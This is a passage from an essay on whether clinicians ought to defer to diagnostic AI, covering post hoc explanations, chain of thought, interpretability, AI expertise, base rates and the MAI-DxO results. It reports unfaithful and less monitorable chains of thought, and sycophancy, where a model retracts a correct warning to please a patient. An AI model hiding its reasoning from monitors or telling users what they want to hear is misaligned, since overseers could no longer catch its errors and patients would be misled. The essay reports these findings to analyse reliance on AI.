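Holm replies that scientific models misrepresent things too. The ideal gas law leaves out the size of molecules and the forces between them, but it still helps people understand how gases behave. The comparison shows that an explanation can simplify and still be useful. But physicists know under what conditions the gas law works and roughly how large its errors are, and a clinician looking at a heat map usually has no such information. Holm himself says the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of well-tested scientific models.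 He also suggests adding text to heat maps to say which features of an area mattered.

Hildt describes an Alzheimer's study in which researchers trained three networks to classify brain scans by the severity of dementia. Each was right more than 82% of the time on the test data. The researchers then used LIME, a common method of post hoc explanation, to find which brain regions each network relied on. The regions overlapped but differed. The networks may have learned to use different signs of the disease, in which case all three explanations could be faithful. Or LIME may have approximated some of the networks badly. A doctor who saw only one network's explanation would have no reason to suspect that a similarly accurate network would have yielded a different one.

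An explanation may not have to be faithful if it gives good reasons. Lim and colleagues consider a language model that writes plausible justifications for another system's recommendations. They compare it to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. If he can make a convincing case for anything, the patient can't learn from his speeches whether the doctor is right. A model that also pointed out the first system's mistakes would be much more useful. Lim and colleagues ask why, if that model was also highly accurate, one wouldn't let it make the recommendations instead.

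### Reasoning in words

The leading language models of 2026 write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This text is easier to read than a heat map, and unlike a post hoc explanation, it is part of what the model uses to generate its answer. A user might therefore hope to learn from it why the model reached its conclusion.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue against treating a model's displayed chain of thought as an explanation. They cite studies which found that it doesn't always faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. Many products also show users only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". Even a faithful chain of thought may not make readers any more likely to reject a wrong answer.

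Experiments on other kinds of explanation give some support to this last worry. In one study that Lack and colleagues describe, many participants failed to notice when a clinical AI's output conflicted with the explanation shown beside it. Some who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts said "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people who saw explanations, including ones written by language models, became more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice. These results support the warning about displayed reasoning only by analogy, and suggest that the danger depends on what the reader already knows.

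Displayed reasoning can still contain claims that a reader can check. If one claim is that a nodule has grown by 4 mm since the last scan, the clinician can measure the nodule. If the claim is true and supports the diagnosis, it doesn't matter to her whether it played any part in producing the answer. But a page of medical reasoning, unlike a proof, can leave out evidence against its conclusion.

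The more often a model writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, the less a convincing argument should raise the reader's confidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right 90% of the time, and that its reasoning seems convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the reader will find the reasoning convincing for 810 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so a convincing argument raises the probability that the answer is right only from 90% to 91%. The reasoning will be unconvincing for 90 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so an unconvincing argument lowers the probability to 82%. Reading the argument is worthwhile mainly because it may reveal a problem, and even then the answer is probably right.

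More capable models may also write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is less "monitorable" than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people reading it are less able to catch problems. Neither finding concerns medical diagnosis, but both suggest that users can't count on displayed reasoning to reveal more as models improve.

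### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to find out directly what happens inside a network. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of its models, by breaking them down into meaningful components and describing how these interact. In December 2026 he explained that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). So clinicians are unlikely to get a complete explanation any time soon of why a large network gave a particular output.

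Researchers can already give partial accounts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "Jacobian lens", a mathematical tool that reads out concepts a language model represents partway through its computation. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" before it answers "Austin", and such a lens could show that. The new version picks out these intermediate steps more reliably than the earlier one, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Lindsey thinks it is becoming more urgent to improve and use techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because its written reasoning may reveal less.

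Similar tools for medical networks could be most useful for finding faults. If researchers discovered that a network's classification of a lung scan depended on the type of scanner, the clinician would have a specific reason to distrust it, even if they understood nothing else about the network. The researchers would have to show that the network used this information, because a network can represent information that has no effect on its output.

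### Can an opaque model teach us why?

A similar dispute in science concerns what people can learn about the world from networks they don't understand. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about, is a more serious obstacle than opacity. On her view, the face classifier described earlier wouldn't help anyone understand crime even if people could follow every step, because no evidence connects the shape of a mouth with criminality. A well-supported model might improve understanding even if its workings remain hidden.

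Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), is less optimistic about what we can learn from a single prediction. He discusses networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, though their designers used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. (Later networks have outperformed conventional models.) Suppose a scientist runs such a network and it correctly predicts a storm. In Beisbart's view, she understands why there was a storm only if she has a largely correct explanation, is justified in accepting it, and can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if conditions had been slightly different.

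What the network gives her amounts to this argument:

1. The input correctly describes the atmosphere at an earlier time.
2. The atmosphere changes in the way that the network's function says it does.
3. So there will be a storm.

An explanation would have to cite something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The network's function may contain a law of nature, but the scientist can't tell whether it does. A conventional weather simulation is also too complex for her to follow in detail, but she knows that its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion. So Beisbart thinks that low link uncertainty isn't enough for an explanation. Strong evidence that the network tracks real correlations only gives her a good reason to believe its forecast.

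Researchers trained a network on the movements of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had already designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

He agrees that people can learn about causes by running a model many times. In one climate study, a machine-learning model reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when its input included the human influence on the climate. This suggests that human activity is a cause of the warming. But the inference is sound only if the model tracks the real relationship and the changed input isn't a proxy for some other cause missing from the data. Scientists must already know a fair amount about the subject to rule that out.

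The same method could work in medicine. Researchers might digitally smooth the edge of a nodule and see whether the network's estimate falls. Lim and colleagues mention a model that linked cardiac arrest patients' outcomes to creatinine, which doctors measure to check kidney function. Other researchers then included it in a new score for deciding who should receive a particular treatment, but somebody still had to investigate why creatinine mattered.

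Beisbart and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to, because he asks what a single forecast explains and she asks what a model can contribute to research. Neither position gives the clinician a reason to reject a well-supported prediction. She can believe that the nodule is malignant before she learns why from the pathologist.

A radiologist's lack of understanding may do more damage to her beliefs over several years than it does at first. Lim and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on automation can lose their skills and become worse at judging when to rely on it. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the AI system starts making mistakes, a radiologist who no longer reads scans herself may not notice.

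## The case that an AI system is not an expert

The arguments from understanding considered so far are about what doctors and patients lose when they rely on an opaque system. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine are interested in what the system itself lacks. In *Experts or Authorities?* they reply to scholars who infer a duty to defer in roughly this way:

1. An AI system predicts much more accurately than the people who use it.
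2. So it has expertise and authority over them.
3. People have an epistemic obligation to rely on such a source.
4. So they have an epistemic obligation to rely on the system's predictions.

Ferrario and colleagues grant that some systems are very accurate. They deny that accuracy, however great, makes a system an expert.

### What an expert can do

The argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the person who has it. Someone who correctly guesses the capital of Mongolia has a true belief but doesn't know the answer, because she got it right by luck rather than ability. A diagnostic system with a good record isn't just lucky, so the dispute is about whether it has the right kind of ability.

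The philosopher Michel Croce distinguishes two kinds of ability that people often confuse. *Research-oriented* abilities help someone advance a discipline, such as spotting a problem that others have missed, thinking of a way to test an idea, and taking an awkward result seriously. *Novice-oriented* abilities help someone improve another person's grasp of a subject, such as working out what a patient already knows and finding an explanation she can follow. Croce defines experts by their research-oriented abilities and authorities by their novice-oriented ones. A brilliant cancer researcher may be very bad at explaining a scan, while a family doctor who has never done any research may be very good at it.

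A system that only returns "malignant" or "benign" does badly on both counts. It doesn't notice that everyone keeps misdiagnosing a certain kind of nodule, or propose a study to find out why. It also gives the same one-word answer to a radiologist and to a frightened patient. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that AI systems don't show the intellectual abilities that expertise requires.

Another argument is that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) summarise the point by saying that to understand something, one must be able to recognise that it is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. A clinician who learns that a nodule is malignant sees that the patient may die and that she has to arrange a biopsy, whereas the AI system outputs a label without grasping either point.

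Croce's standard would exclude many people we normally call experts. Some radiologists read scans all day and never contribute to research. A general practitioner who sends scans to one of these radiologists relies on her because she reads them well, and it would be odd for him to stop on learning that she has never published. So a source can fail to be an expert in this sense and still be one that people ought to believe.

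### The clinician and the system as one knower

Ferrario and colleagues think expertise can still arise from an AI system if a person uses it in the right way. Their proposal combines three ideas.

The theory of *distributed cognition* holds that people and equipment can think together as one system. Its best-known example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how airline pilots keep track of the speeds they need for landing. The crew look these up on a card and set small movable markers around the edge of the airspeed dial. During the descent the pilots compare the needle with the markers, so nobody has to recall a number. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds.

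Roughly, a person *appropriates* a system when she makes it part of her own way of finding things out. Richard Heersmink, whom Ferrario and colleagues cite, describes eight dimensions along which people can be integrated with such tools, all matters of degree. A clinician would be closely integrated with a diagnostic system if information regularly passed back and forth between them, she could count on the system being available, and she had used it for a long time and trusted it. It would also help if she could operate it without thinking about how, could easily interpret its display, and had adapted it to her work. Using it might also have changed how she herself looks at scans.

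The remaining idea is that a group can know things as a group. Croce argues that a collective body can have an epistemic authority that isn't just the sum of its members' authority. A hospital's cancer board, for example, might include a pathologist who can interpret cells, a surgeon who knows which tumours she can remove, and a nurse who is good at talking to families. The board then has a combination of abilities that no single member has. Ferrario and colleagues adapt this account to a person and a machine. They argue that if the person successfully appropriates the system, a *hybrid epistemic agent* emerges, which can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer is then a duty to defer to this agent, which they also regard as the proper object of trust.

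In the scan case, suppose the clinician has worked with the system for years and knows that it tends to mistake scars from old infections for tumours. When it classifies the nodule as malignant, she checks the patient's history for such infections, finds none, compares the earlier scans, and decides that the nodule probably is malignant. She can explain to the patient what this means and what should happen next. The general practitioner who referred the patient has good reason to accept this conclusion, because it draws on both the system's accuracy and the clinician's understanding, and she can explain it.

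### Appropriation or just skilled use?

The proposal fits the general practitioner's position well, but it leaves open what the clinician should do when she thinks the nodule is benign and the system classifies it as malignant. She can't resolve the disagreement by deferring to the hybrid agent, because she is part of that agent and it has no verdict until she decides. The original question therefore becomes how the hybrid agent should reach its verdicts.

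Disagreements also make it harder to see where the pair's understanding comes from. When both judge that a nodule is malignant, the clinician can give reasons from the image. If she gives up "benign" only because the system has a better record, she can't explain what in the image supports the new verdict, and the system can't provide an explanation either. Defenders of the hybrid agent can reply that an expert needs a good grasp of her field, not an explanation for every judgement, since human experts also accept laboratory results they can't fully explain. But on that view, a lack of understanding is a much weaker reason against relying on the system alone.

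It is also hard to say how appropriation differs from ordinary skill with a tool. Clinicians use stethoscopes and scanners skilfully, but few people would say that a doctor and her stethoscope form a new epistemic agent. Heersmink's dimensions don't mark a boundary, because a stethoscope rates quite high on several of them. According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou, Ferrario and colleagues set AI apart from other medical technology because it learns from data, so its designers' knowledge and intentions don't fully determine what it does. This is a real difference between the tools, but it doesn't distinguish appropriation from skill, because a clinician can use a system that learns from data either thoughtlessly or carefully.

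Closer integration doesn't necessarily make the pair more expert either. In an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down addresses in a notebook that he carries everywhere. They count the notebook as part of his memory partly because he automatically accepts whatever he finds in it. A clinician who accepted a diagnostic system's outputs as automatically would be closely integrated with it, but she would hardly be using the abilities that are supposed to make the pair an expert. For the pair to be an expert, appropriation has to include knowing the system's weaknesses and being ready to question it, which is most of what people mean by skilled use.

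The idea does have one practical advantage, because it directs attention to how well the pair performs. As the earlier example showed, a clinician who chooses her overrides well makes the pair more accurate than the system alone, and one who overrides it at random makes the pair less accurate. A general practitioner who only wants the right diagnosis should prefer the first clinician's verdict to the system's output, and the system's output to the second clinician's verdict. He can't tell which clinician he is dealing with just by knowing that she has appropriated the system.

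### Medicine as a search for causes

Kerasidou and Kerasidou reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They ask what an AI system could claim to "know", and leave aside what kind of agent it might be.

They start from Dylan Popowicz's account of why doctors have authority. In his view, doctors know how to carry out a form of inquiry that tends to reach the truth, but have no special acquaintance with the truth itself, so "the ultimate normative 'authority' here is the practice itself". A doctor can therefore tell a patient which reasons are good, what state the evidence is in, and how to go about answering a question. She doesn't have to give the patient a belief to adopt.

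Kerasidou and Kerasidou then argue that machine learning belongs to a different form of inquiry. Western medicine uses observations to form and test hypotheses, and aims to explain facts as well as establish them. Machine learning searches large amounts of data for correlations, and can do so without any prior theory about the disease. They say that doctors' authority comes from a practice of looking for causes, so a system that finds only correlations can't share that authority and should be treated as another useful tool for doctors.

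They consider London's objection that doctors themselves often use treatments that work without knowing why, as with lithium. They answer that medicine treats such cases as gaps in knowledge to fill, and that researchers run trials and look for mechanisms rather than simply collecting more correlations. Following the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, they add that someone who accepts something merely "because it works" has a pragmatic reason to do so but perhaps not an epistemic one.

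This last point depends on what "works" means. A drug works if patients get better, which doesn't show that any particular theory about the drug is true. But a diagnostic system works if its diagnoses are correct. If biopsies have confirmed the great majority of a system's past verdicts, that record is evidence that its next verdict is true, and evidence of truth is an epistemic reason if anything is. Scientists in other fields accept reasons of this kind. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Schliesser (2026) recalls that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random trials, even though some of the simulations were inscrutable in practice.

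Medicine's interest in causes also doesn't mean that doctors need a causal explanation for every answer they accept. Cancer researchers want to know why lung cells become malignant, while a clinician reading a scan wants to know whether a particular patient's cells are malignant. Doctors routinely answer the clinician's kind of question with tests they validated by comparing results with later diagnoses, and a hospital can test an AI system in the same way. On Popowicz's account, an opinion has authority if it results from a practice that makes it likely to be true. The predictions of a system that has passed medicine's own tests seem to meet that condition, even if the credit belongs to the practice rather than the system.

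Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument is stronger for treatment decisions. A treatment may correlate with survival only because doctors gave it to healthier patients, so a doctor who wants to know what will happen if she intervenes does need to know about causes.

They also mention that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved a skin cancer detection system that can operate autonomously in hospitals. If no dermatologist examines the image, it is rather hard to describe the system as just another of a doctor's tools.

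### Authority as a function

The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks that AI systems can be epistemic authorities, and that the usual definition of authority is wrong to exclude them. It defines an authority as someone who can inform us by testimony because they know more than we do. Most philosophers think that testimony requires an intention to communicate and that knowledge requires belief, and present AI systems probably have neither. Yet the relation between a user and an AI system looks a lot like the one between a layperson and an expert. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) lists the resemblances that matter most to Hauswald: in both cases, one side is better informed, and the other defers to it but can't follow how it reaches its answers.

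Hauswald also points out that people already defer to things that don't testify or have beliefs. He therefore defines authority by its function. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) paraphrases his definition of an epistemic authority on a claim as anything that provides "truth indicators" strong enough that a person should adopt the attitude they suggest. If the output "malignant" is a strong enough sign of cancer, the system is an authority on whether the patient has cancer, regardless of what happens inside it.

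Bell objects that, as Hauswald uses the word, a tree's rings would count as an authority on its age because they are an excellent indicator of it. He thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. His objection to Hauswald's use of the word is convincing. But someone who counts 80 rings and still believes the tree is 50 years old, with no reason to think these rings unusual, is being unreasonable. People ought to believe what the rings indicate, even though the rings are plainly not an authority in the ordinary sense.

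We also can't derive a duty to defer from Hauswald's definition, because it already includes the claim that the person *should* adopt the indicated attitude. We need to know whether the clinician ought to defer to a system before we can call it an authority.

In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability matters to users because a radiologist who could lose her licence has a strong motive to be careful, and an injured patient needs somebody to answer for the mistake. But her motive matters to the diagnosis because it makes her more likely to be right, and tests of an AI system measure directly how often it is right. Sailors also rely on printed tide tables, which can't be held accountable, though a sailor can complain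 to the publisher.

Lack and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They note that people don't usually treat clocks, maps or calculators as epistemic authorities, and that trust in such things rests on their design and calibration. But they allow that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a particular task if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. By that standard, a well-tested lung scan system would have a better claim to authority than a chatbot that people consult about everything.

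Bell doubts that there is any fact about what an epistemic authority really is, since philosophers introduced the concept for theoretical purposes. He proposes that we stop revising the definition and treat the AI system *as if* it were a human source, the way a scientist uses a model. To find out whether a conclusion about human sources also applies to the system, we ask which of their features support it, whether the system has similar features, and whether any known difference between them stops those features from supporting the conclusion.

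This method gives a fairly clear result for the duty to defer. A clinician should defer to a more accurate colleague largely because of the colleague's competence and track record, and a diagnostic system can have both. Bell lists human features that AI systems lack, including beliefs, sincerity and a personal stake in the consequences. An accurate output is no less accurate because the system lacks beliefs. Sincerity matters a great deal in a colleague who might lie, but if the system is scored on the outputs it gives clinicians, any tendency to mislead them has already lowered its score. These differences could matter more if conditions changed after the tests, because a conscientious colleague might notice the change and warn people.

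### Boisseau and the shared black box

Boisseau and her critics disagree about the same comparison. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Boisseau criticises a family of arguments based on the fact that laypeople can't see how human experts reach their conclusions. Proponents reason that a specialist is as much a black box to a patient as a neural network is, and that since patients trust specialists, they should trust AI systems in the same way. Boisseau disputes that shared opacity makes the two cases alike, and that both deserve the same blind trust. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to people unscrupulously presenting artificial systems as capable of "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". On a stricter description, the system in the scan case displays a word and the clinician makes the diagnosis.

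Majszak and Sartori defend the analogy only as a claim about authority and trust, and they think her objections fail. They also argue that AI is a new kind of case, in which something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Boisseau seems right that opacity can't support the argument. A fortune teller's methods are opaque to her clients too, and that is no reason to believe her. Patients have grounds for trusting a specialist whose reasoning they can't follow because she has qualified, has treated many people successfully, and works among colleagues who would probably notice if she were incompetent. An analogy based on these grounds would be much stronger, and the corresponding grounds for trusting the system would be its tests and record. But Boisseau's objection doesn't count against the argument from greater accuracy, which doesn't depend on the system and the specialist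 being equally opaque.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, lends some support to the suggestion that something can be both an instrument and an expert. She observes that instruments that learn make inferences scientists used to make themselves. An ordinary scanner produces an image and people decide what is in it, whereas a trained network also determines which patterns matter. Žliobaitė thinks this blurs the boundary between instruments and agents, though she doesn't attribute strong agency to the systems. If she is right, calling the diagnostic system an instrument tells us less than it did when instruments only measured things.

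### Systems that explain themselves and prove theorems

The argument from abilities is easy to make against a system that returns one word. But the language models of 2026 can explain a diagnosis to a child and then to a surgeon, answer follow-up questions, and respond to objections. In many conversations, they serve the purpose of Croce's novice-oriented abilities. Ferrario and colleagues deny that even language models are experts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, the announcement of their paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, but they allow that AI can hold "weak authority in certain contexts". In an earlier version of their abstract, they suggested that language models might lead to a form of authority in the future.

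A model needs more than fluent explanation to be an authority in Croce's sense, because its explanations have to leave the listener better off. Bell mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If a model withdraws a correct warning about cancer when a patient objects that she feels fine, it has adapted to her without helping her. Developers can test whether a model gives way only when it is wrong, as a good teacher would, by having people challenge its correct and incorrect answers and counting how often it gives way in each case.

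The research-oriented abilities are no longer out of reach either. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, described earlier, is a very substantial contribution to mathematics. A defender of Ferrario and colleagues could say that the expert here is the pair, acting as a hybrid agent. That is a fair description of a joint discovery, but it becomes less convincing as the machine does more of the work. A human mathematician who needed a colleague to suggest the problem would still be an expert. Success in mathematics doesn't carry over to other fields, though, and a model that can prove theorems may be mediocre at reading lung scans.

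The remaining question is whether an AI system understands. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model can produce outputs indistinguishable from human judgements by a process that isn't a form of judgement. It lists seven differences between the processes: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) replies that the comparison is lopsided, because it includes the human's whole biological, social and institutional environment but only the part of the machine that generates text. A radiologist works with textbooks, earlier scans and colleagues who correct her, so a fair comparison would also let the model use its tools, such as a program that checks its proofs.

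Even a fair comparison may not settle whether a model understands, because people mean different things by understanding. If understanding is the ability to connect facts and work out what would have been different in other circumstances, a model that reliably answers new questions of this kind has at least some of it. If it also requires caring about the truth or being aware of it, as the account that Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarise may suggest, correct answers can't show that a model understands. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes judging an AI agent by whether it is demonstrably competent, makes falsifiable claims and *behaves* in an epistemically virtuous way. Engineers can test all of this without knowing whether the agent understands anything.

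The ability argument therefore still works against narrow classifiers, but against the best language models it increasingly depends on a demanding notion of understanding. The more demanding that notion becomes, the less obvious it is that a source must have such understanding before a clinician ought to believe its reports.

### A thermometer is no expert either

Even if Ferrario and colleagues are right about every AI system, and the one analysing the lung scan is only an instrument, the clinician may still have a duty to adopt its prediction.

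Suppose a father feels his daughter's forehead and decides that she has no fever, but a good thermometer then reads 39.5°C. The thermometer has no understanding, no intellectual virtues and no interest in his daughter. He is still being unreasonable if he goes on believing that her temperature is normal and has no reason to think the reading is wrong. His mistake is to ignore evidence much better than his own, rather than to fail to respect an expert.

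One might object that a thermometer only provides a measurement, which a doctor then uses to make a diagnosis, whereas the system answers the same question as the clinician. A pregnancy test is closer to the system, since it gives a yes-or-no answer to a question that a doctor might also try to answer by examining the patient. A doctor who dismissed a positive result because the woman didn't look pregnant would make the same mistake as the father.

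People used thermometers for more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat, so the fact that somebody now understands how thermometers work may not set them apart from AI systems. Early users could compare one thermometer with another, and check whether it gave the same reading each time they put it in melting ice. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes a similar argument about AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can reasonably rely on the network because researchers have convincingly established its reliability empirically, even though nobody fully understands what it has learned.

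Denying that AI systems are experts therefore blocks one argument for the duty but does not refute the duty. Defenders of the duty can instead rely on the simpler principle that people who want the right answer ought to go by the best evidence they have. Bjerring and Busch's example of the new blood test already relied on this principle.

*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* reports interviews with obstetricians and midwives about AI that interprets recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour. The staff were willing to include a reliable tool in their decision-making but did not regard it as an epistemic authority. The study takes this to mean that they would keep that authority for themselves, because treating the tool as an authority would require them to be prepared to change their beliefs when it disagreed. But anyone who uses a reliable tool has to be prepared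 for that. A midwife would have no reason to look at the tool's output if it could never change her mind about whether a baby was in distress.

Whether an AI system is an expert or an instrument affects how a clinician should rely on it. A thermometer reading should not replace all of a doctor's other reasons. If a child is flushed and shivering and the thermometer reads 36°C, the doctor takes the temperature again. For the same reason, it is more natural to weigh an instrument's output with other evidence than to treat it as preempting that evidence, though the other evidence may add nothing if the reading is good enough.

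An instrument also can't be expected to detect when it is being used incorrectly. A thermometer gives a high reading if the patient has just drunk hot tea, so the nurse has to ask. A radiologist given the wrong patient's scan might spot a missing rib and call the ward, but a system trained only to classify nodules would classify the scan as usual. The less of this checking a system can do, the more the clinician or someone else at the hospital has to do before the clinician is obliged to believe the result.

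## Whether an accuracy record settles the case at hand

A father should believe a thermometer over his own hand because he knows it measures temperature better. The arguments for a duty to defer to an AI system rely on a similar assumption, that the system is more accurate than its user in the case at hand. But the clinician with the lung scan knows only that the system was right about 930 of 1,000 earlier scans and that she was right about 860. Today's scan wasn't among them, so she has to work out what those results show about it.

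### When most positive results are wrong

Suppose a condition affects 1% of people. A test for it has 90% *sensitivity*, which means that 90% of people with the condition test positive, and 90% *specificity*, which means that 90% of people without it test negative. If 10,000 people take the test, the expected results are:

| | Has the condition | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
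| Negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test gives the right result for 9,000 of the 10,000 people, so it is 90% accurate. But only 90 of its 1,080 positive results are correct, or about 8%. Healthy people are so much more common that the tenth of them who wrongly test positive far outnumber all the people who are ill.

A positive result is still useful evidence. It is nine times as common among people with the condition as among people without it, so it raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the condition, a positive result from the same test, with the same 90% accuracy, would raise the odds from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of 79%.

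Overall accuracy can even favour a useless method. Someone who told all 10,000 people they were healthy, without testing any of them, would be right 99% of the time. If people always had to defer to the more accurate source, they would have to believe this person over the test.

The example also limits the track-record argument. On yes-or-no questions, the more accurate of two sources is right in most of their disagreements, but it may be wrong in nearly all disagreements of one kind. Suppose a clinician examines the same 10,000 people with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Suppose also that, among the people who have the condition and among those who don't, her errors are independent of the test's. Their disagreements then divide as follows:

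| | Test right | Test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive, clinician negative | 18 | 792 |
| Test negative, clinician positive | 1,782 | 8 |
| All disagreements | 1,800 | 800 |

The test is right in 69% of the disagreements, as the more accurate system was in the earlier example. But when the test is positive and the clinician thinks the patient is healthy, the test is right only 2% of the time. If she accepts the positive result in these cases because the test has a better record than she does, she will almost always be wrong. She can see this without special information about the patient, as long as she knows how rare the condition is.

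Defenders of the duty can reply that she should adopt a calibrated probability rather than a label. A calibrated system would report 8% after a positive result, and believing that would do her no harm. This is a good reply, but a system calibrated for one group of patients may not be calibrated for another. If its developers calibrated it in the specialist clinic, it would report 79% for the same result in the general population. A hospital can correct the figure by changing the starting odds if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not, because disease in people who feel well is often at an earlier stage, with fainter signs that are easier to miss.

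The lung scan record could mislead the clinician in this way because it includes only scans for which biopsy or long follow-up settled the diagnosis. Doctors mostly biopsy nodules that look suspicious, so cancer may be more common among those 1,000 patients than among the people whose scans she normally reads.

### Which earlier patients count

A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system does badly. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients had scars on their lungs (the figures are again invented):

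| | Patients | System right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scars | 900 | 864 (96%) | 774 (86%) |
| Scars | 100 | 66 (66%) | 86 (86%) |
| All | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 860 (86%) |

If today's patient has scars, the clinician has the better record with such patients, so she would be wrong to rely on the total of 930, even though it is correct.

She could look at the system's record on the patients most like this one, but every patient belongs to many groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*. This patient may also be over 80, a former smoker and left-handed. Each feature she adds makes the group more like the patient but also smaller. The system was right about 66 of the 100 patients with scars, so its long-run accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 75%. If only 10 of those patients were over 80, and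 the system was right about 7 of them, the plausible range would be about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to be much use to her.

A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases, and to divide patients only by features that could affect the system's accuracy. Scars could affect it because they change the image, but left-handedness almost certainly couldn't. Choosing these features takes medical knowledge, so the clinician can't determine the relevant accuracy from the record alone.

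The same problem affects her own record. She may have no more evidence of her own accuracy on patients with a very rare lung disease than of the system's. Doubt about whether the system's record applies is therefore not automatically a reason to prefer her own judgement. She needs some reason to think that the unusual feature reduces the system's accuracy more than hers.

### How far AI systems now outperform doctors

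Early comparisons gave only modest support to the assumption that AI is more accurate. The 2018 retinal system described earlier had a small lead, which narrowed considerably once clinicians had patients' notes. Bjerring and Busch also cite a study in which a classifier and two expert neuroradiologists used the same brain images to distinguish recurring tumours from radiation damage. The classifier was right in 12 of 15 cases, and the neuroradiologists in 7 and 8. That is a large difference, but with only 15 cases the classifier's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

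Microsoft's study of its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, used far more cases. The researchers turned 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, and added a separate set of more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO gathers the facts in stages. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask the patient, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

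*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study in more detail. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second program, the "gatekeeper", has the whole case file but reveals a finding only when the panel or a human physician asks for it. The panel and the physicians could therefore get the same information, but they had to know what to ask for.

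EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results for the October study:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The AI's lead over physicians is 61 percentage points when the physicians work from memory, 47 when they can look things up, and 33 on the more typical cases. Even 33 points is far more than the gaps of two or three points that Jäger considers too small to create an authority.

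Neither extra testing nor memorisation explains MAI-DxO's lead well. In the earlier version, ordering more tests tended to go with higher accuracy, but one of MAI-DxO's cheaper settings was right in 80% of cases at about $2,400 per case, whereas the physicians were right in 20% at about $2,960. To check whether the underlying model had memorised the published cases, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent ones, most of which came out after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest.

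The choice of physicians matters more. The 21 in the earlier version were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the October study did not include specialist teams either. The results are strong evidence that a general practitioner with a baffling patient would do well to consult such a system, but they don't show that it is better than the kidney specialist he would otherwise send the patient to. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital.

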